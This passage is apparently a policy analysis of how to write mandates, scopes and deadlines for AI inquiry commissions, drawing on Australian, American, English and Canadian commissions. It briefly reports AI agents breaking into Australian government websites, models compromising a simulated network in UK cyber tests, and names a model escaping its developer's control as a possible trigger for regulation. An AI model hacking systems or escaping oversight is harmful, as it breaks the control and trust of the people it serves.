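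Even a policy inquiry into AI may need some study of past incidents. Australia's federal government gave that work to a separate group. After OpenAI's models entered government websites, the prime minister's department led a quick review by several agencies. Its 18 recommendations included considering mandatory deadlines for companies to report hacking by AI agents and AI behaviour its developers did not intend, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government released the recommendations on 10 November, the day it announced plans for binding safety rules for frontier AI companies.

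That arrangement is quick and spares a policy commission from acting as an investigator, but officials may go easy on their own agencies' mistakes. A drafter who wants outsiders to investigate could give a commission two or three named incidents and ask what happened in each. The commissioners could then check their proposals against those incidents. For example, they would need a better reporting rule if the one they recommended would not have revealed the OpenAI intrusion any sooner.

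### Findings, options, recommendations and draft laws

Drafters also have to decide how far the commissioners should go beyond describing the facts. Some commissions, such as President Biden's commission on the Supreme Court, have no duty to recommend anything. Others must set out options with the drawbacks of each, or recommend one to the government.

Findings are usually easier to agree on than remedies. Members of the New South Wales inquiry voted 6–1 to remove recommendations for a halt to data-centre approvals, but the report kept its finding about combined effects. The chair, Abigail Boyd of the Greens, cast the only dissenting vote and attacked the "data centre frenzy" in her foreword. A charter can protect findings from such disputes by requiring members to approve them separately, before voting on recommendations.

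A list of options suits disputes over values. Commissioners can estimate how many jobs a policy would put at risk, but they have no special authority to say how much unemployment a state should accept in return for growth. The drawback is that a minister can receive the list and choose none of the options.

Recommendations make inaction easier to see because anyone can count them. When Malinauskas announced the royal commission, the opposition leader, Ashton Hurn, pointed out that a state parliamentary committee had already made 15 recommendations on AI, and asked how many the government had carried out.

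South Australia's commissioners must recommend changes to policy, legislation or institutions, and must consider the need for practical action in the short to medium term. But Malinauskas has set more modest expectations. He said AI is developing so fast that the commission "won't necessarily give all the specific policy prescriptions" for individual models, though it could design the general framework.

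A charter can go further and require draft legislation, which would force commissioners to make hard choices that even detailed recommendations may leave to someone else. Australia's federal Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence made 46 recommendations in its final report, including licences for large data centres and other AI infrastructure. But according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee left open who would need a licence, who would issue it and how it would fit with existing planning approvals.

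However, drafting bills takes time and specialist lawyers, and legislators will rewrite much of the text anyway. Commissioners who agree on a principle may also disagree over the wording of a clause. A mandate would limit these problems if it required draft text only for the few measures that the commissioners think the legislature should pass first. For the rest, they could say whom the law should cover, who should enforce it and what the penalties should be.

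### Adding and dropping topics

Many mandates end with a clause that lets members add subjects. The Senate's data-centre inquiry could consider "any other related matters", and the terms of South Australia's earlier AI committee include a nearly identical phrase (Parliament of South Australia, *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Such a clause is useful when a new problem emerges partway through an inquiry, but it also gives lobbyists an argument for including their favourite subjects.

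Permission to drop a topic is at least as important for an AI commission. The South Australian commissioners had worked for less than six weeks when the federal government announced its plan to regulate frontier AI companies. The 46 federal recommendations followed about three weeks later. Parts of the state inquiry's work on AI regulation may now be redundant, and the commissioners might better spend that time on schools or hospitals.

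A charter could let the chair add a topic or set one aside, provided the chair publishes the reasons. The government should also have to publish its reasons for removing a topic. Otherwise, ministers could quietly drop a subject once the evidence became uncomfortable.

### Defining AI

A mandate can go out of date through its definitions as well as its topics. The 2024 terms of reference for the Australian Senate's committee on adopting AI singled out generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. Two years later, the federal government was dealing with AI agents that had broken into its websites. The terms did not exclude agents, but they directed attention to the technology then in the news.

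Defining AI by what it does is safer. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the data-centre inquiry quotes a definition from CSIRO, the national science agency. It covers technologies that solve problems and perform tasks to achieve set objectives "without explicit guidance from a human being". The definition names no technique, so it should still apply when new techniques appear.

A definition like this may still leave out simpler automated systems that cause the same harm. Robodebt calculated many debts by averaging people's annual income, a fixed formula that hardly counts as AI. A mandate on public services should therefore cover "AI and other automated decision systems". South Australia's definition seems wide enough, since Piper Alderman reads it as covering automation and decision support as well as generative AI.

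Frontier AI needs a definition that stays current as the technology changes. The Australian government describes it as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". That works for a mandate, especially if the drafter specifies that "current" means at the time of the final report. It is too vague for a law, because companies have to know whether the law applies to them, and the government has not yet set a threshold. Where to set the threshold and how often to revise it are good questions for the commission. Writing a fixed amount of computing power or a list of models into the mandate would prejudge the answers.

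### Signs of a bad mandate

A mandate's most serious defect is that nobody can name a decision the report would inform. A drafter should be able to point to a bill, a budget or an official who will need the answer. South Australia's commission passes this test on schools and hospitals, which the state runs, but does much worse on national law. The federal government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027 with a focus on data centres and copyright, neither of which the state's commissioners can examine. Hurn called the inquiry "a $3 million headline on the taxpayer dime", which is a fair warning about everything except the parts on public services.

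Including topics outside the creator's legal power is another bad sign, though a commission with such a mandate can sometimes still be useful. Walsh expects the federal government will ultimately have to regulate AI, but he thinks a state inquiry could push it to act. South Australia did something similar when it led the way on banning social media for under-16s. The creator should state in the mandate which recommendations are advice to another government.

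Governments can also combine their powers, as South Australia and the federal government did for the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion. A joint AI inquiry might have been able to cover copyright and cybersecurity as well. But that would have required federal agreement, and Malinauskas announced his plan without first telling the prime minister.

Some mandates presuppose their conclusions. On 5 August 2026 a Tasmanian parliamentary committee resolved to study AI data centres. Its terms of reference also ask it to recommend the "future legislation and regulations necessary to" protect public resources and the environment. Members who concluded that existing law was good enough would struggle to say so within those terms. South Australia's terms lean the other way on one subject by requiring the commissioners to study how AI could simplify business regulation, which assumes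 that simplifying it this way is a good idea.

Baird also assumes part of the answer in her proposal. She writes that the debate over whether the government needs to act "should be over", so her commission would mainly decide how. A legislature is entitled to choose the goal and ask only about the means, as Congress did with base closures, but Congress has not agreed on a goal for AI. Commission members who doubt the need for regulation would find it hard to sign the report, which would then lack the unanimity that Tama found so valuable. Adding "if any" to the question about companies' responsibilities would let those members argue their case and oblige the others to answer it.

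## What commissions on the courts show

Commissions on the American courts have had mandates ranging from one boundary dispute to the whole judicial system, and most of their charters and reports are public. President Biden appointed the most recent one in 2021 to study the Supreme Court. It is the clearest example of a commission whose creator did not ask it for recommendations.

### President Biden's commission on the Supreme Court

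During the 2020 campaign, many progressives wanted Joe Biden to support adding justices to the Supreme Court, which was about to have a 6–3 conservative majority. Biden instead promised a bipartisan commission on court reform. In Executive Order 14023, issued on 9 April 2021, he asked it for an account of the current debate, the history of earlier ones, and an analysis of the main arguments for and against reform, including "an appraisal of the merits and legality of particular reform proposals". The order allowed up to 36 unpaid members, who had 180 days from their first public meeting to report. The commission would close 30 days after reporting.

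Biden chose mostly law professors, plus a few retired judges and advocates, for the Presidential Commission on the Supreme Court of the United States. The members did most of the work themselves, in groups that each researched a topic for the full commission, such as the size of the court, according to LegitEye's *US president Biden's Supreme Court commission holds its first public meeting*. The commission's *Final Report* (2021) lists only three full-time staff, all from the government's general administrative agency, but thanks more than 70 research assistants who helped individual members.

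The Presidential Commission on the Supreme Court of the United States heard 44 witnesses, consulted 23 more experts and received over 7,000 public comments. It then debated its draft chapters in public, in October and again in November. Its *Meeting Minutes* (2022) for the November session show how hard it was for such a varied group to agree even on how to describe past events. Three members wanted the chapter on history to cover the Senate's rejection of Robert Bork, a conservative nominee, in 1987. Another replied that it was late to start on this and that the commissioners would probably never agree on what Bork's defeat meant. The commission's final report covered his defeat in the introduction and gave both sides' accounts of it.

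The chapter on adding justices had a similar problem. Adam White, of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, said the arguments for and against now read like "two ships passing in the night", because neither side answered the other. He supported the draft anyway, since it described both positions accurately, which was all the president had asked for.

The commissioners did reach conclusions on some questions, mostly legal ones. They found that Congress has broad authority to change the number of justices. They also thought the court would probably strike down the reforms that would most directly reduce its power, unless the country first amended the Constitution. On smaller matters they came close to making recommendations, writing, for example, that an advisory code of conduct for the justices "would be a positive step".

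But the commissioners took no position on whether to add justices or limit their terms, the two proposals most people were arguing about. They seem to have retreated on term limits. An October draft had said there were "principled reasons" for term limits (Saenz 2021, *Biden Supreme Court commission delays final report to December 15*) and appeared to show a consensus in their favor. In the final version, the commissioners discussed how to design term limits "without taking a position" on their merits.

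### How the commission extended its own deadline

The first public meeting took place on 19 May 2021, 40 days after Biden signed the order, and lasted about half an hour. The report was therefore due on 15 November. That month the commissioners decided to add another public debate, and a source told Saenz that they wanted "a little more time to work through this important substance".

On 19 November, four days after the deadline, the commissioners voted unanimously to amend their bylaws, which had repeated the 180-day limit. They approved the report on 7 December, day 202, and sent it to Biden the next day. A commission can't change a president's order by amending its bylaws, so the extension relied on Biden not objecting. He was the only official recipient, and no bill or budget depended on when the report arrived, so the 23-day overrun did no visible harm.

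Deadlines for commissions still matter. This commission's deadline was easy to miss because nobody needed the answer by a particular date, which was also the main complaint about the commission.

### Whether it was designed to achieve nothing

Conservatives and progressives made much the same criticism. Jipping (2021), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, called the commission "a way to say something about court reform in general without committing to anything" in *Biden's Supreme Court Commission Does What He Intended*. Progressive groups dismissed the report as an academic exercise, according to Bloomberg Law's *Commission ducks Supreme Court court expansion, term limits*. Erskine (2021), in *Commission on court reform tweaks draft materials as it nears final report*, noted that some Democratic lawmakers had already complained that the work was too tepid, and that two conservative members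 had resigned in October. The final report lists 34 commissioners.

Bloomberg News' *Supreme Court Expansion Clamor Resumes as Biden Commission Wraps* said the commission had given Biden "a year of cover" from calls to expand the court. Those calls resumed as soon as the commission finished its report.

In the commission's defense, it did what Biden had asked. Its report also brought together the history, legal arguments and practical problems of each proposal, and AP's *Biden's Supreme Court Commission Releases Final Report* suggested that people drafting later proposals might use this material. For someone writing a term-limits bill, the commission's report discusses how long the terms should be, how to treat the sitting justices and what to do if the Senate refuses to confirm anyone.

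The Supreme Court later took up one of the ideas, adopting a code of conduct in November 2023, and Biden proposed 18-year terms for justices and a binding code in July 2024. It's hard to give the commission much credit for either step. The court acted after months of press reports about gifts to justices, and Congress did not pass Biden's proposals.

The work also changed some commissioners' minds. Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, told the November meeting that she had started out hesitant about major reforms but now thought the court needed structural change. Within days of the final vote, she and the Harvard professor Laurence Tribe wrote in The Washington Post that their service on the commission had persuaded them to support adding justices. Readers could not have learned this from the report, because the commissioners had agreed to describe the disagreement without saying how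 many of them were on each side.

The unanimous vote had limited value because Biden's commissioners agreed only that they had described the debate fairly, whereas the unanimous panels that Tama found so influential had agreed on what the government should do. The critics were right that this could not lead to a decision, though the fault lay more with Biden's mandate than with the commissioners.

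### Three court commissions with a practical problem

Congress asked three earlier bodies to address the rising caseload of the federal courts of appeals, which rank between the trial courts and the Supreme Court. New appeals rose from 3,899 in 1960 to 15,629 in 1973. Each regional court of appeals covers a group of states called a circuit, and a recurring question was whether to split the largest circuits.

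The Hruska Commission, chaired by Senator Roman Hruska, took up the problem in 1973. The Federal Courts Study Committee looked at it again in 1989 as part of a much wider study, and the White Commission, under the retired Supreme Court justice Byron White, returned to it in 1998. The table compares the three with Biden's commission.

| | Hruska Commission | Federal Courts Study Committee | White Commission | Biden's commission |
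|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created | October 1972, by statute | November 1988, by statute | November 1997, by statute | April 2021, by executive order |
| Mandate | Recommend new circuit boundaries, then changes to the structure and procedures of the courts of appeals | Study all federal and state courts and write a long-range plan | Study the circuits, especially the Ninth, and recommend changes in boundaries or structure | Analyze the arguments for and against Supreme Court reform |
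| Members | 16 | 15 | 5 | Up to 36 |
| Time allowed | 180 days for the first report and 15 months for the second, both from the ninth appointment | 15 months from the law's effective date | 10 months of study and 2 of writing | 180 days from the first public meeting |
| Delivery | First report on time; second after a nine-month extension | On time, with parts of the mandate not done | On time | 23 days late |
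| Budget | $270,000, later raised to $606,000 | $600,000 over two years | $900,000, of which it spent about $500,000 | No fixed sum |
| Main advice | Split the Fifth and Ninth Circuits; create a National Court of Appeals | Many small reforms, plus moving many cases out of the federal courts | Keep the Ninth Circuit whole but divide its court of appeals into three regional divisions | None on the main proposals |
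| Result | Congress split only the Fifth, and did not create the new court | Congress passed many of the smaller reforms within a year | Congress did not adopt the plan | No legislation |

### The Hruska Commission's two phases

*Public Law 92-489* (U.S. Congress, 1972) separated the question of where to draw the boundaries of the appeals courts' circuits from the much harder one of how those courts should work. The first report was due 180 days after the ninth of the 16 members was appointed, and the second was due 15 months after that appointment. Counting back from the due dates puts the appointment around 21 June 1973, eight months after the law passed.

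The commissioners held hearings in ten cities and delivered the first report on 18 December 1973, the last day allowed. They recommended splitting the Fifth Circuit, which then ran from Florida to Texas, and the Ninth, which covers the West.

The commissioners also learned a good deal about the second phase from the first. Witnesses who had come to discuss boundaries kept proposing structural changes as an alternative to new circuits. The commissioners received hundreds of useful responses to a preliminary report, but the deadline left people very little time to write them. A Senate committee report in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *9/19/74 S3052 Commission on Revision of the Federal Court Appellate System* (1974) explains that the commissioners wanted to circulate another preliminary report in the second phase and give people longer to respond, because "realignment appears relatively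 simple" compared with the remaining questions.

The commission asked for nine more months. The House committee explained that the problems had turned out to be "so great that additional time and money were necessary". Congress had set the deadline by statute, so changing it required another statute. A Senate committee approved the bill in March 1974, but it did not reach President Ford until 19 September, two days before the second report was due. A statutory deadline is therefore much harder to change than one in a presidential order, and a commission that expects to need an extension should ask for it early, as this one did.

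The Commission on Revision of the Federal Court Appellate System (1975) made 22 recommendations in its second report. The most ambitious was a National Court of Appeals, whose seven judges would settle questions that divided the regional courts and that the Supreme Court had no time to decide. A "substantial majority" of the members supported each recommendation, and they did not try for unanimity.

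Congress never created the new court. It split the Fifth Circuit, effective 1981, nearly eight years after the commission proposed it, but did not split the Ninth. The one major structural change Congress made therefore came from the phase with the narrow question and the short deadline. This gives some support for dividing a mandate the same way, although Congress also rejected half of the first report.

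The mandate also had a serious gap. Congress told the commission not to consider changing which disputes can enter the federal courts, even though sending an overloaded appeals court fewer cases is one way to relieve it. Several witnesses complained that this limit made the task harder. The commissioners obeyed it, designing only ways to handle more cases, and wrote that nobody should read anything into their silence on the question.

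### The Federal Courts Study Committee's wide mandate

In 1988, by contrast, Congress gave a new committee 15 months and $600,000 to make a "complete study" of the federal courts and the courts of all 50 states, and to produce a long-range plan.

The Federal Courts Study Committee (1990) split into three subcommittees and relied heavily on unpaid law professors and advisers. In December 1989, it sent out 5,000 copies of its tentative recommendations, and in January it heard more than 270 witnesses in nine cities. Even so, it admitted that it "could not meaningfully study the courts of the fifty states", which it blamed on a lack of time and money, and it listed at least 23 subjects for others to examine.

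The committee also estimated that if Congress had already adopted its main proposals in 1988, the appeals courts would have received about 17 percent fewer cases that year and the trial courts about 37 percent fewer. The committee called these figures rough, and some of the assumptions were optimistic, but legislators could still use them to see which proposals mattered most.

Congress acted quickly on the committee's proposals. A bill to carry them out reached the House on 26 July 1990, less than four months after the report, according to the Congressional Record index entry *Federal Courts Study Committee*. By December much of it was law, including a default time limit for bringing lawsuits under new federal statutes and clearer rules on when federal courts can hear related state claims.

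This looks like a counterexample to Tama's finding that narrow mandates work better. One explanation is that the report consisted mostly of small, separate proposals, so legislators could pass the easy ones without accepting the rest. Four members of Congress also sat on the committee, and two of them chaired the House and Senate subcommittees responsible for the courts.

Congress left out the committee's most important proposal, which was to end most "diversity" jurisdiction. This jurisdiction lets federal courts hear many lawsuits simply because the two sides come from different states. By the committee's own figures, the change would have accounted for just over half of the reduction in appeals, but lawyers and judges were used to the existing system and Congress kept it. The committee's effect on the caseload was therefore much smaller than the number of its recommendations adopted would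 suggest.

### The White Commission's unwanted compromise

By 1997 the argument was mainly about the Ninth Circuit. The Senate passed a bill to split it, the House did not agree, and the two houses created a commission as a compromise. The law gave Chief Justice William Rehnquist 30 days to appoint five members. He appointed them in 23, and they first met less than a month later.

The commission worked efficiently because it had few members and a definite question. It employed a director, one secretary and a research assistant, and the courts' research center did most of the studies. The researchers surveyed federal judges and a national sample of lawyers who had recently handled appeals. Responses came from 85 percent of the circuit judges, 81 percent of the district judges and more than 3,000 lawyers. The commissioners put a draft online in October 1998, allowed a month for comments and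 finished on 18 December, exactly on time and with about $400,000 unspent.

The Commission on Structural Alternatives for the Federal Courts of Appeals' *Final Report* (1998) concluded that splitting the Ninth Circuit "would be impractical and is unnecessary". It recommended that Congress keep the circuit for administrative purposes and divide its appeals court into three regional divisions, with a further panel to settle conflicts between them. The commissioners also drafted the statute to make these changes.

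Congress did not pass the proposal, a compromise between splitting the circuit and leaving it alone. People on both sides seem to have preferred continuing the argument to accepting the compromise. The commission had a narrow mandate and reported on time, but that was not enough to create a majority.

The Hruska Commission had recommended the opposite 25 years earlier to the day. The White Commission praised its predecessor's analysis and described the criteria in the earlier report as still valuable, but said that "vast changes" since then had led it to a different conclusion.

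### An English royal commission on wrongful convictions

In March 1991, England's Court of Appeal freed the Birmingham Six, who had spent 16 years in prison for pub bombings they did not commit. The government announced a Royal Commission on Criminal Justice the same day. It was asked to examine how well the system convicted the guilty and acquitted the innocent, a far broader subject than the wrongful convictions that had caused the scandal.

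The commission, under Lord Runciman, reported in July 1993 and made 352 recommendations. The best known was to create an independent body to investigate possible miscarriages of justice, because the Home Secretary, a politician, still decided which old cases went back to the appeal court. Parliament created the Criminal Cases Review Commission in 1995, and it began work in 1997.

On the right to silence, the government did the opposite of what most of the commissioners advised. They wanted to keep the rule that a jury could not hold a suspect's silence in a police station against him. In 1994 Parliament changed the law to let juries draw conclusions from silence in some circumstances.

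Two years was not long for such a large subject, but the politics changed in that time. The country had its third Home Secretary since the commission's appointment, and public debate had moved from wrongful convictions to rising crime. The proposal for a new review body survived because it solved the problem that the Birmingham Six case had exposed, and few people were prepared to defend the old arrangement. The commission's advice about police questioning had neither advantage, so it was more vulnerable to the change in politics.

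### What carries over to AI

Some questions about AI resemble the ones that Biden's commission handled well. Two examples are whether existing law lets an agency order a company to stop training a model, and whether a state can regulate a model that a federal statute already covers. Legal scholars can answer these from public documents in a few months, and their answers should hold until the law changes. A panel of professors with a small staff would be a cheap and sensible choice for this work.

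A commission like Biden's on the Supreme Court would be a poor choice for judging how dangerous frontier AI is. Everything Biden's commissioners needed was on the public record, including the court's decisions, the Senate's votes and two centuries of argument about both, but the most important evidence on frontier AI is inside the companies. A commission that could read only the published debate would mostly summarize what each side already says, as the Supreme Court report did on adding justices. That would be harder to justify for AI, because some of the disagreement is over facts that someone could check.

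The court commissions had access to information that an AI commission can't count on. The 1988 statute required federal agencies to give the study committee whatever information it reasonably needed, and the courts kept their own detailed statistics. White wrote to the chief judges to ask for their cooperation, and his surveys got unusually high response rates. The statute's requirement, copied into an AI commission's charter, would apply to government agencies but not to OpenAI or Anthropic.

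The White Commission did set a useful example in how it treated insiders. It called judges both "producers and consumers" of the appeals courts' work and gave their views special attention, but refused to treat their preferences as decisive. AI developers are in a similar position, because they know more than anyone about how their models behave and also have a great deal to gain or lose from the rules.

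Publishing a draft is another practice worth copying. All four American bodies did it, and the Hruska Commission regretted only that it had allowed too little time for replies. The White Commission fitted a month for comments into a single year. A month would take up a ninth of the time that South Australia's AI commissioners have, but it would let engineers point out technical mistakes before the final report reached legislators. The commissioners would have to keep confidential or dangerous details out of the draft.

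The Hruska Commission's trouble with jurisdiction shows the risk of excluding a subject from a commission's mandate. A government could easily make the same mistake with AI if it asked a commission how agencies should cope with a growing number of incidents but barred it from advising on what companies may release. If the government has a good reason for such a limit, it should at least let the commissioners report how much the excluded subject affects the problem.

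The biggest difference between commissions on the courts and commissions on AI is how long their advice stays useful. Congress could still act on the Hruska Commission's plan for the Fifth Circuit after almost eight years, because the circuit covered the same states and its caseload had grown. Few recommendations about a particular AI model would last that long, though advice on who receives incident reports or who can order a company to fix a fault might.

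Court reformers could also wait for evidence. In 1990, the study committee declined to propose changes to the federal sentencing guidelines, partly because they were so new, and asked others to study them. That was reasonable for rules that would govern prison sentences for decades. An AI commission that applied the same principle would have to postpone judgment on almost everything, because the technology and the rules are always new.

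The committee was also very uncertain about how fast the caseload would grow, and the way it handled this uncertainty suits AI better. It recommended modest reforms for the present, described several radical ones, and urged early study of the radical ones in case continued growth made them unavoidable. AI commissioners could also name the event that should prompt each stronger measure, such as a model escaping its developer's control during testing. Legislators could then debate the measure before the event, when they have time, and would not need to appoint another commission afterward.

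## Setting the deadline

The Hruska Commission had 180 days to deliver its first report, but the count began only when the ninth of its 16 members was appointed. The report was therefore on time even though it came 14 months after the law passed. The length of a deadline means little unless the reader also knows which event starts the count.

### The dates in a charter

Straus lists five dates that American statutes commonly set for a commission:

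| Date | Usual starting event | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment of members | Enactment, or occasionally the arrival of funds | 15 days to 18 months |
| First meeting | Enactment, or the appointment of some or all members | About half of statutes set a limit |
| Interim report, if any | Varies | Varies |
| Final report | First meeting, enactment, appointments, or a fixed calendar date | Under six months to three years or more |
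| Termination | Final report, enactment or appointments | 60 days after the report, for the veterans' commission |

A task force on Puerto Rico's economy had a 15-day limit, and a commission on risk assessment had an 18-month one. Congress wanted a report on the cost of higher education in less than six months but allowed the Antitrust Modernization Commission at least three years.

Drafters have no standard deadline to copy, even for commissions on the same subject. In 2021, members of Congress introduced six bills to create a commission on COVID-19. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposals for a COVID-19 Congressional Advisory Commission in the 117th Congress* (2021) found that the proposed commissions were similar in many respects but that their reporting timelines varied.

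### The starting event

The event that starts the clock determines who bears the burden of a delay. If the deadline is counted from enactment, the burden falls on the commissioners, who have five months less to work if congressional leaders take five months to pick them. The advantage for legislators is that they know on the day the law passes when to expect the report.

If a deadline runs from the appointment of members, it matters how many must be appointed before the time starts. A bill for a national AI commission (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023) made the interim report due six months after the appointment of "all Members", so a single empty seat would have kept the six months from starting. The Hruska Commission's rule was safer because it required only a majority to be appointed.

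Counting the report's deadline from the first meeting best protects the commissioners' working time, but the charter should then also say when that meeting must happen. About half of statutes don't, so the report may have no fixed due date.

Tying a deadline to funding can cause the same problem. Congress set the deadline for appointing members of a commission on manufactured housing at 60 days after the commission received its funding. This kept the members from starting work without money, but it also let Congress delay the commission by not funding it.

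The choice of which event a deadline is counted from hardly matters for the White House's Super Intelligence Force, because its two possible due dates are only 11 days apart. But it could easily shift a congressional commission's deadline by half a year.

### The Pentagon committee's fixed date

Congress set calendar-date deadlines for the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, a group of senior Pentagon officials. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), took effect on 18 December 2025. It required the defense secretary to set up the committee by 1 April 2026 and the deputy secretary to report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027. One of the committee's six tasks is to write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist now, including artificial general intelligence, usually understood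 as AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

If the secretary used all the time allowed for setup, the committee had 305 days before its report was due. Any further delay would shorten that period, because the report date is fixed. The law requires a meeting only once every three months, so the committee could comply with as few as three meetings before it reports.

A fixed date still makes sense here. The statute names most of the members by office, such as the vice chief of staff of the Army, so nobody has to search for candidates or negotiate over them. The defense committees in Congress also know that the report will arrive in late January, early enough to use in the next annual defense bill. The committee writing the report is authorized until the end of 2027, so it can keep meeting for 11 months while Congress considers its advice.

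A fixed date would be riskier for a commission of outsiders. Straus points out that even a delay in passing the bill leaves the commission less time to work. A sponsor who writes "31 December" into a bill in January is assuming that Congress will pass it quickly, which often doesn't happen.

### The setup period

Straus's warning that setup may take six months or more applies to commissions that have to find all their members and staff after the law passes. FedScoop reports that a bill from Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds would require a commission on AI and the workforce to be fully in place within 45 days of enactment. Party leaders would choose ten members of Congress, who would then appoint other members, including experts from outside government. The deadline is ambitious because the second round of appointments can't start until the first is finished.

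Bodies made up of officials usually start sooner, though the Super Intelligence Force, which took 11 days, was unusually fast. During Trump's first term, a White House committee of senior research officials took nearly two months to hold its first meeting on AI, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Trump administration is discussing America's AI future today* (2018).

South Australia did much of the setup for its royal commission before the official start date. When the South Australian government's *Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence* page announced a start date of 1 October 2026, the government had not yet appointed commissioners or settled the terms of reference. It did both in the 52 days between the premier's announcement and the start date. Congress can't appoint anyone to a commission that doesn't exist yet, but its leaders could agree on names while the bill is pending,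 which would cost nothing and might save months.

### A time budget

A drafter can check whether a deadline suits a mandate with simple arithmetic:

> days per question = (total days − setup − drafting − review) ÷ number of questions

Here the total runs from the starting event to the due date, and setup includes only the work that remains after the starting event. Review covers outside comments, fact-checking and the members' final votes. The formula assumes that all questions are equally difficult and that the commissioners study them one at a time. Neither assumption is quite true, so the result is a rough guide.

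Suppose Congress asked a commission four questions, as Baird proposes, and gave it six months from enactment, or about 182 days. If setup took 180 days, the commissioners would have two days to study all four questions and write the report. If they halved the setup time to 90 days and spent only 60 days on drafting and review, they would still have just eight days to study each question.

South Australia's commissioners have 273 days to cover seven subjects. If they need 30 days to hire staff and organize themselves, 45 to draft the report and 45 for review, they have 153 days left for study, or about 22 per subject. The 30- and 45-day figures are illustrative and don't come from the commission. Twenty-two calendar days include about 16 working days, and fewer over Christmas. The South Australian Government has also promised public submissions, community forums, surveys, industry roundtables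 and targeted consultations, which must fit into the same period.

The table shows variations on the example. Every row includes 120 days of overhead except the fourth, which includes 180 days for setup and 90 for drafting and review.

| Commission | Total days | Overhead (assumed) | Questions or subjects | Days for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia, as planned | 273 | 120 | 7 | 22 |
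| South Australia, with three more months | 365 | 120 | 7 | 35 |
| South Australia, with only four subjects | 273 | 120 | 4 | 38 |
| Congressional commission, six months from enactment | 182 | 270 | 4 | None |
| Congressional commission, six months from first meeting | 182 | 120 | 4 | 16 |
| Pentagon committee, set up on time | 305 | 120 | 6 | 31 |
| Pentagon committee, set up 60 days late | 245 | 120 | 6 | 21 |

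Dropping three of South Australia's subjects would give the commissioners slightly more time for each remaining one than extending the deadline by three months. When the field is changing quickly, dropping subjects is usually better because it doesn't delay the report.

Commissioners can also divide the work. If the three South Australians each led separate subjects, they could spend about 66 days per subject. But two of the three would know most subjects only through a colleague's draft, and they would all need extra time at the end to debate the drafts. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the Super Intelligence Force set up three committees at its first meeting, on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Dividing the work this way suits officials who already run the relevant agencies better than it suits outsiders who have to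 agree on a single report.

### How much AI changes while a commission works

In April 2026 an AI model became the first to beat a small, weakly defended computer network that the UK government's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that two OpenAI models had compromised its most difficult simulated company network in every run they completed. The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The two results were still less than eight months apart, a shorter period than the South Australian inquiry took. A commission that had gathered its evidence on hacking in April and reported in December would have badly understated what AI could do.

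Other measures also show fast change. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that AI models' efficiency at choosing experiments in AI research had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Slower estimates put the doubling time at around five months for cybersecurity skills and seven for software development. If a skill doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over *T* months. The next table applies this formula to the time between gathering evidence and publishing a report.

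| Time from evidence to report | Doubling every 3 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 months | 8 times | 3.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 15 months | 32 times | 8 times | 4.4 times |

These trends may not continue, and each covers a narrow set of tasks. An eightfold gain in a model's efficiency at choosing experiments does not imply an eightfold increase in danger or job losses. But the figures are a good reason for commissioners to be wary of any recommendation that depends on AI being unable to do something.

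The order in which commissioners study their subjects also affects how old the evidence is when the report comes out. In the South Australian example, they would finish the first subject on about day 52 and the last on about day 183. When the report came out on day 273, the evidence on the first subject would be about seven months old and the evidence on the last about three. It therefore makes sense to start with subjects that change slowly, such as which state laws already apply to AI, and to study what the models can do last.

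### Whether to hurry

Baird's argument for speed is mainly political. She thinks government has only a short time in which it can still shape the outcome. Tama's finding that a crisis discredits existing policy only for a while also suggests this. Straus adds that a short deadline may reduce a commission's cost, and that a long one can prevent the government from getting timely advice. A short deadline also gives the chair a good reason to reject minor subjects.

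Several arguments favor allowing more time. Straus warns that a rushed commission may produce poor work or fail to complete its mandate, as happened with the Federal Courts Study Committee's work on the state courts. Commissioners who disagree about what a model can do may want it tested, and designing and running a new test can take weeks. Small organizations need time to prepare evidence. Members who start out as opponents need time to reach agreement, and Baird herself wants a commission whose participants "can learn from each other". Even President Biden's Supreme Court commission, which described a debate that was almost entirely on the public record, took 202 days.

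Keeping evidence current is a weaker reason for a short deadline than it seems, because commissioners can update their facts in the last few weeks by asking the companies and testing institutes what has changed. They can't reach a compromise that quickly if they have barely discussed the subject. Political timing is a stronger reason, provided that somebody can name the bill or budget that will need the report and say when. Without such a date, a very short deadline mostly lets the government avoid consulting people.

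### Canada's 30-day sprint

On 26 September 2025, the Government of Canada (2025) announced an AI Strategy Task Force and a public consultation, which it called a "30-day national sprint". The sprint was to run through October, and the task force members, most of whom came from companies and universities, were to share their ideas in November. According to Darpan Magazine, AI minister Evan Solomon said that a new national strategy would follow by the end of the year, nearly two years earlier than planned.

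The government saved time by choosing the members before announcing the group, which let work begin five days after the announcement, and by not asking them to agree on anything. It assigned three or four people to each of eight themes, such as research, security and public trust, and asked them to consult their own networks. The federal industry department, ISED, received 32 separate reports from 28 members. The public consultation drew more than 11,000 responses.

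Critics objected to both the timetable and the membership. The open letter *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy* (2025) argued that 30 days at short notice was too little time for people to give meaningful written advice on such a complex subject. The signatories wanted the government to keep the consultation open until 2 February 2026, add members who would represent the public more fairly, and rewrite a survey they considered biased. They refused to take part in the meantime. The Centre for Free Expression's *CFE joins call for Carney government to implement better consultation* (2025) counted about 40 organizations and more than 120 individuals among the signatories.

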